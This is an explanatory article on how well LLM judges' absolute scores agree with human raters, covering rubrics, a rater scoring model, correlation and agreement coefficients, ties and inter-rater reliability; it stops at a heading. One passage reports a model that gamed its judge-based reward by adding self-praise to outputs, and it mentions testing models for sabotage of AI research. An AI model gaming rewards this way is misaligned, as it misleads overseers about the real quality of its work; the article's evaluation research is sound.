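# How well AI judges agree with people when scoring one response at a time

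## What an absolute score is and what agreement with people means

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that evaluates responses written by a model or a person. It receives a prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, and returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasoning. An absolute score is the grade a judge gives a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Researchers also call absolute scoring "pointwise scoring" or "direct assessment". *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes an instruction and some content and returns a judgment, with or without an explanation.

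People use AI judges because much of what language models write has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear. People can, but it takes time and money. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 long research reports, which is cheap for this kind of work. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an expert oncologist's labels cost up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each.

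Developers now rely on AI judges for important tests. Anthropic has used a toolbox called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

Training needs even more scores than testing does. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) attributes two sources of reward, human preferences and AI feedback, to work from 2022. AI feedback scales far better. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run on prompts with about seven yes/no criteria each. Judging the whole run cost roughly $12.

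When a judge's scores are used to train a model, the judge's errors affect what the model learns. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average made up most of the reward. The model learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had completed successfully, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing only the judge, while keeping the same rubric, meaningfully changes the trained model.

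### One response, from prompt to score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why leap years exist and why 1900 was not one. The chatbot answers that the Earth takes slightly less than 365¼ days to circle the sun, so the calendar adds a day every fourth year. It says this overcorrects a little, so years ending in 00 skip the extra day. This explains 1900 but is wrong as a general rule, because years divisible by 400, such as 2000, are leap years.

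The judge receives the question, the answer and a rubric, meaning written instructions for scoring. This one describes each score:

- 5: answers both questions accurately and completely
- 4: answers both, with a minor gap
- 3: answers both, with an error that the reader would take away
- 2: answers one of the two
- 1: answers neither

The instructions tell the judge to give its reasoning before the score. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this order "Reason-then-Score". (Prometheus, a family of models trained specifically to grade, uses similar inputs.) The judge writes that the response gives the right cause and accounts for 1900 but omits the 400-year exception, which it calls a minor gap. It ends with "Score: 4", and a script extracts the 4.

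A teacher with the same rubric gives the response a 3, because a reader would now believe that February 2000 had 28 days. The teacher's and the judge's scores differ by a point, though neither reading of the rubric is absurd. Researchers compare the judge's score with the teacher's, which is the human reference. In other studies, the reference is the average of several people's scores.

### Other ways to ask for a verdict

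A judge can also score a response without a rubric. For an overall Likert rating, the prompt gives only a short ordered scale, here usually 1 to 5, and perhaps some qualities to consider. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt of this kind, in which the judge gives one whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. The judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7.

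The rubric could also have been a list of separate criteria. For the leap-year answer, the list might ask whether the response explains the extra day, mentions the overcorrection, accounts for 1900 and states the 400-year exception. The judge answers yes or no to each, and the share of yes answers is converted to a score. The response meets three of the four criteria, which on a 1–5 scale gives 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. If the rubric's writer adds a fifth criterion, that the response contain no false statement, the same response meets three of five and gets 3.4, which rounds to the teacher's 3. So whoever writes the list, rather than the judge, decides how much the error matters.

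*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric gives a set of yes/no answers. Both holistic and analytic rubrics can include descriptions of each level, so this classification only partly overlaps with one based on level descriptions.

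In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie, instead of scoring each on a scale. If the leap-year answer were compared with one that includes the 400-year exception, the judge and the teacher would very likely both pick the fuller answer, and they would not have to agree on whether the first deserves a 3 or a 4. But the result doesn't show whether either answer is good, since one of two bad answers can still win. Mao and colleagues therefore call pointwise scoring indispensable where an application needs calibrated judgments. Absolute scores can also be converted into comparisons (the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie), but a single comparison can't be converted into scores. Scoring also takes fewer judgments when there are many responses, since ten responses need ten scores but 45 comparisons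 to cover every pair.

### Where a score comes from

A simple model helps to sort out the ways in which two raters, human or machine, can differ:

**score = severity + stretch × perceived quality + prompt effect + noise, rounded to a permitted value**

Severity here means the score a rater gives to an average response to an average prompt, so a harsh rater has a low value. Perceived quality is how far above or below other responses to the same prompt the rater judges a response to be. For a language model, the term is shorthand for whatever features of the text affect its score. Stretch converts perceived quality into points on the scale. The prompt effect shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, and noise is the variation when the rater scores the same response again.

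With invented values, the leap-year scores could arise like this:

| | Severity | Stretch × perceived quality | Prompt effect | Noise | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Teacher | 3.0 | 1.0 × −0.4 = −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3 |

Each term gives a judge its own way to depart from people.

- **Severity.** The judge can score everything higher or lower than people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient judges stood 219 points apart.
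- **Stretch.** The judge can turn the same difference in quality into a larger or smaller difference in points. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked pieces of code much as a human rater did but reported a gap 2.8 times as large between the raw and the improved versions. That comes from one rater and 20 pairs, so it is an illustration more than an estimate.
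- **Perceived quality.** The judge can reward things that people do not. Mao and colleagues found judges giving partial credit in school mathematics for reasoning that was not there, where teachers deducted the points.
- **Prompt effect.** The judge can raise or lower every answer to a given prompt by an amount that people would not. These shifts are large: Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in a judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.
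- **Noise.** The judge can return a different score on a second run. When Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, had judges score each transcript five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5 varied a good deal.
- **Rounding.** The judge can use fewer values than the scale permits, as Landesberg's did, with about 20 different scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

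The model is a rough version of ones that psychometricians use for exams and their markers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one of these, a many-facet Rasch model, to human and machine ratings of summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater (subtracted, so a harsh rater has a high value), δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, and τ is the height of the step from score c to the next one up. The steps need not be equal, so the model can represent a rater who often gives 4s but hardly ever a 5, which plain rounding cannot. This Rasch model has no term for stretch. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded response model with a near equivalent, a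 parameter for how sharply scores respond to quality.

It takes scores for many responses, not a single pair, to show which term is responsible. The judge's 4 might come from leniency or from a failure to weigh the false rule. Arithmetic can undo a constant offset or stretch, but it cannot supply a distinction that the judge never made. Choi and colleagues plotted the quality implied by judges' scores against human scores. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' curves rose along with the human one at different slopes, which they interpreted as the same quality on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the curves flattened or fell, which suggests that the judges were measuring something else.

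### Three questions about agreement

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) note in *Judge Reliability Harness* that AI judges can approach human-level agreement on open-ended text. Whether that is good enough depends on what "agreement" means, and it could mean at least three things.

One kind of agreement is whether the judge gives the same number as people do. This matters when there is a pass mark. If a company publishes only answers that score 4 or more, it would publish the leap-year answer using the judge's score but not the teacher's. Gupta and colleagues use a cut-off in Bloom, a tool for testing model behavior. They count a behavior as present when the judge scores a transcript at 7 or more out of 10, then report the share of transcripts that qualify. A small shift in severity can move many transcripts across the cut-off. Every term of the model affects this kind of agreement, and correlation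 is a poor guide to it because the usual coefficients (Pearson's and Spearman's) ignore a constant offset that measures of exact agreement would register. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, despite the 219 points between them.

People can also ask whether the judge puts responses in the same order. A ranking of models needs only this, and it needs it only on average. If every model answers the same prompts, severity and prompt effects fall equally on all of them and cancel, and noise shrinks as the number of prompts grows. What survives averaging is a difference in perceived quality that favors one model's habits, such as length. (Rounding can do damage too, if a lenient judge gives nearly everything a 5.)

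A judge's ranking of systems can therefore agree with people much more than its single verdicts do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems in pairs. The median agreement between their single verdicts and human votes was 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the median judge's ranking put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the human order. One judge's ranking matched on only 21, so averaging over verdicts doesn't guarantee a ranking close to the human one. Two rankings can also match when the scores behind them differ. Gupta and colleagues reproduced an earlier ranking of four Claude models by their bias toward themselves, but got different absolute figures.

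The distinction between agreeing on scores and agreeing on order predates AI judges. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes it for people who rate photographs. A researcher who wants the highest-rated faces needs raters who rank faces consistently, but one who wants every face above a fixed score needs raters who agree on the scores.

The last question is whether the judge and people pick the same best answer to a single prompt. This matters for an application that generates several answers and shows the user the best one. Severity and prompt effects cancel again because they apply equally to every candidate, but no averaging reduces the noise, and rounding can leave the best answer tied with the rest. Good agreement over a large pool of responses is weak evidence that a judge can make this choice, because it can result from tracking which prompts tend to get good answers.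 Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over 5,000 prompts, which many teams would accept. When it chose among four answers to each prompt, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

Some applications need more than one kind of agreement. To select training examples, *Qwen-AgentWorld* generated three candidates for each query, had a judge choose the best, and discarded the query if that candidate scored below a minimum. This left 7,094 of the 10,250 queries. The judge had to pick the right candidate and also give it the right score.

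## Pearson, Spearman and measures of exact agreement

A study that compares a judge with people usually reports one or two coefficients, and the choice matters a lot. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* applies 20 of them to each of four data sets and reports very different values for the same ratings. Five responses are enough to see why. Suppose a person and a judge score them like this:

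| Response | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Judge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |

The judge is lenient by 0.8 points on average and uses only the top three values of the scale, but it never scores a worse response higher than a better one.

### Three correlations

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores fall on a straight line. Writing h for the human's scores, j for the judge's, and a bar for a mean:

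$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}}$$

Here the top is 5.0 and the two sums of squares are 10 and 2.8, so r = 5.0/√28 = 0.94.

Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of scores. Tied responses share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the judge's scores become the ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5. This gives ρ = 9/√90 = 0.95.

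Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the human and the judge both put the same response higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. The usual version, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_j)}}$$

where C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, T_h the pairs that only the human ties, and T_j the pairs that only the judge ties. Five responses make ten pairs. The judge ties A with B and C with D, and puts the other eight pairs in the human's order, which gives 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89.

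### Measures of exact agreement

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from both raters. Within-one agreement also counts scores one point apart. *M-GATE* (2026) reports within-one agreement for a translation and grammar benchmark. The judge matches the human only on D and E, so exact agreement is 40%. Within-one agreement is 80%.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap:

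$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |j_i-h_i| = \frac{2+1+1+0+0}{5} = 0.8$$

The mean signed difference keeps the direction of each gap, and here it is also 0.8 because the judge never scores below the human. On real data it can be far from the mean absolute error. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's grades for German law exam answers, out of 100, with the average of three human reviewers' grades. The mean signed difference was −0.01 points, so the judge was neither harsh nor lenient overall, but the mean absolute error was 10.8 points, so its grade for any one answer was typically off by about a tenth of the scale.

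Some matches would occur even if the judge assigned its scores at random. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the observed share of matches and P_e the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. For the five responses P_e is 20%, so κ = (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.25. This is a severe verdict, partly because plain kappa treats a 3 in place of a 1 as no worse than a 3 in place of a 2. Weighted kappa takes the size of the miss into account. In the form that *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data visualization, uses for ordered scores:

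$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,E_{ab}}, \qquad w_{ab}=(a-b)^2$$

O is the observed share of responses with human score a and judge score b, and E is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The average squared gap between the human and judge scores for the same response is 1.2. The average across all combinations of a human score and a judge score, whether or not they belong to the same response, is 3.2. Quadratically weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.2/3.2 = 0.625, or 0.63 rounded.

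With linear weights, where a two-point miss counts twice as much as a one-point miss, kappa is 0.44. The same ten scores can therefore have a kappa of 0.25, 0.44 or 0.63 depending on the weights, so a kappa reported without its weights gives little information. The quadratic version is the most common index in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews, followed by Pearson and then Spearman.

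The last measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is standard in medicine and psychology. It splits the variation in scores into differences between responses, differences between raters, and a remainder. Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, give the absolute-agreement version for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)MS_W+\frac{k}{n}(MS_R-MS_W)}$$

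For n responses and k raters, the three mean squares measure variation between responses (B), variation between the raters' averages (R), and the remaining variation (W). Here they are 2.85, 1.6 and 0.35, so the ICC is 2.5/3.7 = 0.68.

Like kappa, the ICC has several variants, and researchers often don't say which one they used. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists six. The consistency version removes the last term of the denominator, so one rater being more lenient no longer lowers the value, which rises to 0.78. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend calculating both versions, since a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement one indicates a systematic offset between raters. Other variants measure the reliability of the raters' average instead of a single rater's score, and give 0.81 (absolute agreement)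 and 0.88 (consistency) on these data.

(A further coefficient, Krippendorff's α, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It handles any number of raters and missing scores. With squared gaps it also comes to 0.63 here.)

Measured by exact agreement, this judge gives the wrong score more often than the right one, although its Pearson correlation of 0.94 would look excellent on its own. Conventional labels don't settle how good the judge is. James reports that many researchers consider an ICC above 0.75 strong, a level this judge doesn't reach, and that the verbal scales for kappa have no universally accepted thresholds.

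### Which changes of scale each statistic registers

Most of this spread comes from how each statistic responds when the judge's scores shift, stretch or change their spacing unevenly while keeping the same order and ties.

| Statistic | Shift the judge's scores | Stretch the judge's scores | Bend the judge's scale | Convert both raters to a new linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | unchanged | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
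| Spearman, tau-b | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Exact agreement | changes | changes | changes | unchanged |
| Within-one agreement, mean absolute error | changes | changes | changes | changes with the size of a point |
| Quadratic kappa, absolute-agreement ICC | changes | changes | changes | unchanged |

In terms of the scoring model given earlier, the correlations ignore stretch as well as severity. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Quadratically weighted kappa equals

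$$\kappa_w = r \times \frac{2 s_h s_j}{s_h^2+s_j^2+(\bar h-\bar j)^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of each rater's scores (dividing by n). The fraction is 1 when the two raters have the same mean and the same spread, and smaller otherwise. For the lenient judge it is 0.66, and 0.94 × 0.66 is about 0.63. So the whole drop from Pearson to weighted kappa comes from the judge's offset and its narrower range. Removing the offset alone would bring kappa up to 0.78, and matching the spread as well would bring it to 0.94.

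James calls the expression on the right the concordance correlation coefficient. The absolute-agreement ICC has almost the same form and approaches weighted kappa as the number of responses grows, so reporting both on a large sample adds little. The values 0.63 and 0.68 differ because there are only five responses.

The "unchanged" entries also assume that the scale doesn't cap any scores. On a 1–5 scale, an extremely lenient judge can lower the correlation by giving the same top score to responses that people scored differently. For example, if a judge added two points to every human score but could not exceed 5, the scores 1 to 5 would become 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, and Pearson would fall from 1 to 0.88.

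### One bad response

Now take nine responses, eight of them good and one poor:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The human gives four of the eight good responses a 5 and the other four a 4. In each group, the judge gives two responses a 5 and two a 4, so its scores are unrelated to the human's, and Pearson and Spearman are both 0. Adding the ninth response, which both raters score 1, raises Pearson to 0.84 but Spearman only to 0.36.

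The difference arises because the ninth response is far from the others. On the original scale it is about three points below the average, and Pearson multiplies the two raters' distances from the average, so this one response contributes most of the total. Ranks limit that distance, because the worst of nine responses is always just one place below the next. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give a more extreme example from research on machine translation. They added one extreme point to a small invented data set, which brought Pearson to 0.99 while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

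| Statistic | Lenient judge, five responses | One bad response among nine |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Spearman | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Tau-b | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Exact agreement | 40% | 56% |
| Within-one agreement | 80% | 100% |

Weighted kappa and the ICC penalize a judge whose scores differ from people's in mean or spread, as the lenient judge's do. But they use squared distances, as Pearson does, so one outlying response can inflate them just as easily. They also aren't always stricter than Pearson. In the example with nine responses, both raters have the same mean and spread, so weighted kappa equals Pearson exactly and the ICC is slightly higher.

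The judge did find the bad response, so the 0.84 is not a mistake. A company might be well served by using this judge to block terrible answers, but one that wants the best of several good answers would do as well to pick at random. Neither company could tell from the 0.84 whether the judge suited its purpose.

### A published case

The same pattern seems to appear in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on model editing, which means changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. The researchers edited facts into several models and asked questions that require combining the new fact with an old one. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the answers from 0 to 5 for fluency and for factuality, meaning whether the answer reasons from the new fact. To check the judge, human raters scored 100 of the answers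 with the same rubric.

| Dimension | Judge's mean | Human mean | Pearson | Spearman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 3.21 | 3.17 | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.029 |
| Fluency | 4.34 | 4.39 | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.108 |

The judge does about equally well on both dimensions by Pearson, but clearly worse on fluency by Spearman. Fluency is the dimension where scores are near the top of the scale. A plausible explanation is that most answers were fluent and earned a 4 or a 5, the judge and the humans often disagreed about which, and a few garbled answers that everyone scored low kept the Pearson correlation high. The wider experiment certainly included garbled answers, since average fluency ranged from 21 to 99 out of 100 depending on the model and the editing method.

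This is an interpretation, since the table gives averages and coefficients but not individual scores. The mean factuality score is 3.2, but for one combination of model and editing method, 56.7% of the judge's factuality scores were 5 and 24.2% were 0. If both raters used only two values, Pearson and Spearman would be identical. The small difference between Pearson and Spearman for factuality may therefore reflect scores clustered at both ends of the scale more than scores spread evenly along it.

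The means in the table rule out a large average offset, which neither correlation could do. The p-values that Ye and colleagues report with the correlations are much less informative. All are below 10⁻¹⁸, and Ye and colleagues treat this as evidence that the judge is reliable. But these p-values only test whether the true correlation is zero, and hardly anyone would expect zero from two raters using the same rubric. Interval estimates are more informative. The standard approximation puts the true Pearson correlation between about 0.80 and 0.90 for fluency and between 0.83 and 0.92 for factuality, so 100 answers are too few to show that it differs between the two dimensions.

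### Whether ordinal ratings call for Spearman

Some researchers choose Spearman because ratings are ordinal, meaning that the scores have an order but no fixed distances. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used it for this reason to compare nine judges with trained human raters. The step from 4 to 5 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 1 to 2. Pearson treats the steps as equal, so its value depends on numbers chosen for convenience. If the lenient judge and its human counterpart both called their top grade 10 instead of 5, their opinions would be the same, but Pearson would rise from 0.94 to 0.98 while Spearman stayed at 0.95.

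The argument is sound but limited, because ranks also have distances, which depend on the mix of responses in the sample. Among the nine responses above, the score 1 becomes rank 1, the four 4s share rank 3.5, and the four 5s share rank 7.5. Spearman treats the step from 4 to 5 as larger than the step from 1 to 4, which would fit almost no rubric. Tau-b avoids this because it uses only the order within each pair of responses.

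It is also hard to treat ratings as purely ordinal throughout an analysis. Spiliopoulou and colleagues averaged three raters' scores to form their human reference, which assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. Their main analysis, which looks for judges that favor their own answers, is a linear regression with a separate offset and slope for each judge, though they repeated it with a method for ordinal data as a check. Anyone who averages a judge's scores over a benchmark or uses them as a training reward makes the same assumption about distances, and for those uses Pearson is arguably more relevant than Spearman.

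Choosing between Pearson and Spearman doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that neither detects a constant offset. If a human scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, then Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are all exactly 1, even though none of the judge's scores match the human's. Even weighted kappa is still fairly high, at 0.71. Sunkavalli's essay-scoring judges, described earlier, show that large offsets occur in practice.

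It seems best to report both Pearson and Spearman. Each takes one line of code, and a large difference between them is a sign that a few extreme responses, or a nonlinear relationship between the judge's scores and people's scores, may be responsible for the result. Deutsch and colleagues likewise advise measuring Pearson alongside Kendall when both the scores and their order matter.

### Ties and bunched scores

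AI judges often give tied scores because they usually score in whole numbers on short scales. In 2022 translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analyzed, GPT-4 gave the same score to both translations of a sentence in 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Older metrics that output long decimals tied in about 1% of pairs or fewer. Human scores were also often tied, in up to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation had errors.

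Tau-b handles ties awkwardly because it gives no credit when the judge and the human tie the same pair, yet it reaches 1 only if they tie exactly the same pairs. This is why the lenient judge got 0.89 without putting any pair in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that a human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces every tie but swaps the top two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, separating four translations that the human considered equal. The two metrics get nearly the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77.

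Deutsch and colleagues instead propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the metric correctly orders or ties. By this measure, the two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60, the lenient judge scores 0.80, and the judge of the nine responses scores 0.44. Pairwise accuracy is also biased, against raters that rarely give tied scores, so Deutsch and colleagues combine it with a procedure that treats small differences in score as ties.

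Averaging the human scores creates the opposite mismatch. *Metric Match* points out that an average of several raters can be fractional while the judge gives whole numbers. If the human averages for three responses are 3.67, 4.00 and 4.33, and the judge gives each a 4, the judge is never off by more than a third of a point. But Pearson and Spearman are undefined, because the judge's scores don't vary and both formulas would divide by zero. Exact agreement is 33%, or 100% if the averages are first rounded to whole numbers.

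Undefined correlations occur in practice. On at least one part of the *BenGER* rubric, the judge gave all 15 model-written answers the same score, so Nagl and colleagues marked the correlation as not available but still reported the mean absolute error. Undefined correlations are more of a problem when researchers calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results, because software commonly leaves out the undefined ones. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation metric's scores into a few wide buckets, its average correlation rose sharply, because the sentences with closely matched translations, which are the hardest to rank, now had constant scores and were left out of the average.

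Bunching affects chance-corrected measures too. If two raters each randomly gave a 5 to 90% of responses and a 4 to the rest, they would match 82% of the time, but kappa would be zero. In *Play Favorites*, the three human raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, yet their average α was 0.28. A value this low can mean that the raters are unreliable, or that the sample contained too few poor responses for their reliability to show. James mentions Gwet's AC1 and AC2, which estimate chance agreement differently and are steadier when one score dominates.

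However, a gap between raw agreement and kappa doesn't prove bunching. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a data set with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one dominant category. These figures imply chance agreement of about 51%. For a yes/no rating, chance agreement is already 50% when both answers are equally common, so 51% would indicate almost no dominance by either answer.

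### What a minimal report should contain

More coefficients are not necessarily the answer. Choi and colleagues compared Pearson, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's α across several judges and found broadly similar patterns, with little insight into why a judge and the humans disagreed. The most informative thing a paper can print is the cross-table of human and judge scores, which for a 1–5 scale has 25 counts. Every statistic in this section can be calculated from it, and a reader can see at once whether the judge is lenient, avoids the low scores, or owes its correlation to a handful of failures. (If the human reference is an average, the paper should publish the list of paired scores.)

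Where space allows only a few numbers, a reasonable minimum would be:

- the number of responses and prompts, and whether the human reference is one rater's score or an average
- both raters' means and spreads, or better, how often each used each score
- Pearson and either Spearman or tau-b, each with an interval
- the mean absolute error, plus weighted kappa or an absolute-agreement ICC, with the exact variant named
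- the share of pairs that the judge ties, and the number of correlations that were undefined
- the same statistics between one human rater and another

*M-GATE* reports the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the average score of three AI judges and the average score of three human raters. It also reports the mean signed difference, the mean absolute error, and exact and within-one agreement. Averaging removes noise, so a single judge would probably correlate less well with a single human rater.

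*M-GATE* also sensibly bootstraps its confidence intervals. It draws 5,000 new samples from the scored items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. This avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which bunched grades do not. That assumption can cause large errors. Fang and colleagues simulated data with no true agreement and applied the standard test for the ICC, which should give a false positive 5% of the time. With one heavy-tailed distribution and 200 cases, it gave one 20% of the time, and larger samples made the error worse. When several responses share a prompt, the bootstrap should resample prompts and keep each prompt's responses together, because those responses are not independent evidence. A judge that has to choose among answers to the same prompt also needs a separate measure of agreement within prompts.

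## How far human raters agree with one another

The statistics described so far treat the human scores as fixed, but a different group of raters would have given different scores. If two teachers grade the same answers and their grades correlate at only 0.5, an AI judge is unlikely to correlate with either of them at 0.95, because part of each grade depends on the teacher rather than the answer. A judge's correlation with human scores therefore depends partly on how well the raters agree with one another.

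### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that would recur if comparable raters scored the same responses again. For one rater's scores, the usual estimate is the average correlation between pairs of raters. The attenuation formula gives the effect of imperfect reliability on a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{human}}}$$

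Here r_true is the correlation the judge and the humans would have if neither had noise, and each R is a reliability. Suppose r_true is 0.9, the judge's reliability is 0.9 and the human reference's is 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.45 = 0.60, which looks mediocre even though the judge closely tracks the judgments people share. A perfect judge, with r_true and reliability both equal to 1, would still reach only √0.5 = 0.71.

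Averaging several people's scores raises this ceiling. Each score has a part that other raters share and a part peculiar to the rater, and the peculiar parts tend to cancel. If pairs of raters correlate at r̄ on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With r̄ = 0.5, three raters have a reliability of 0.75, and the ceiling rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

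In the attenuation formula, the "true" score is only what the raters have in common, including any bias they share. If all of them favor long answers, that preference becomes part of the true score, and a judge with the same bias scores higher for it.

### Sixteen managers and one judge

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business recommendations written by another model. To check the judge, 16 practicing managers rated the recommendations for ten scenarios on the same four 1–5 scales, giving 40 scores each. The mean Spearman correlation between two managers' scores was 0.158 across all 120 pairs. The judge's correlation with the managers' average scores was 0.715.

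Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare these two numbers directly and conclude that the judge substantially exceeds the human benchmark. But 0.158 is the correlation of one person with another, while 0.715 is the correlation of the judge with an average of 16 people, which is a much less noisy target. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much less noisy:

$$R_{16} = \frac{16 \times 0.158}{1 + 15 \times 0.158} = \frac{2.528}{3.37} \approx 0.75$$

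A fairer benchmark is how well one manager would correlate with the average of the other 15. That average has a reliability of 0.74. If the manager differs from the group only through noise, the attenuation formula gives √(0.158 × 0.74) ≈ 0.34. By this benchmark, the judge's correlation is still about twice that of a typical manager, instead of more than four times.

The same formulas show what the study might have reported with fewer managers. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.83 (0.715 divided by the ceiling of 0.87) between the judge and the managers' shared opinion.

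| Managers averaged | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for any judge | One further manager | This judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

So the same judge, scoring the same recommendations, could have a correlation of 0.33 or 0.71 depending on how many people the researchers recruited. Correlations from two studies are hard to compare unless both report how many people were on the panel and how well they agreed with one another.

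These figures are approximations. The formulas are exact for Pearson correlations among interchangeable raters, but these are Spearman correlations, and some pairs of managers agreed more than others, with correlations as high as 0.88. The 40 scores also come from only ten scenarios. On justification quality alone, the judge's correlation was 0.915, which is above the estimated ceiling. That could be luck, since there were only ten recommendations, or the managers may have agreed more on that scale. Anyone with the raw scores can avoid the formulas by correlating each manager's scores with the average of the other managers' scores.

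The low agreement between managers may also be weak evidence about their judgment. Their scores averaged 4.58 out of 5, so there was little variation for them to agree on. The AI judge gave much lower scores, averaging 3.53, and only 57.5% of them were within a point of the managers' average.

### The same mismatch with a different result

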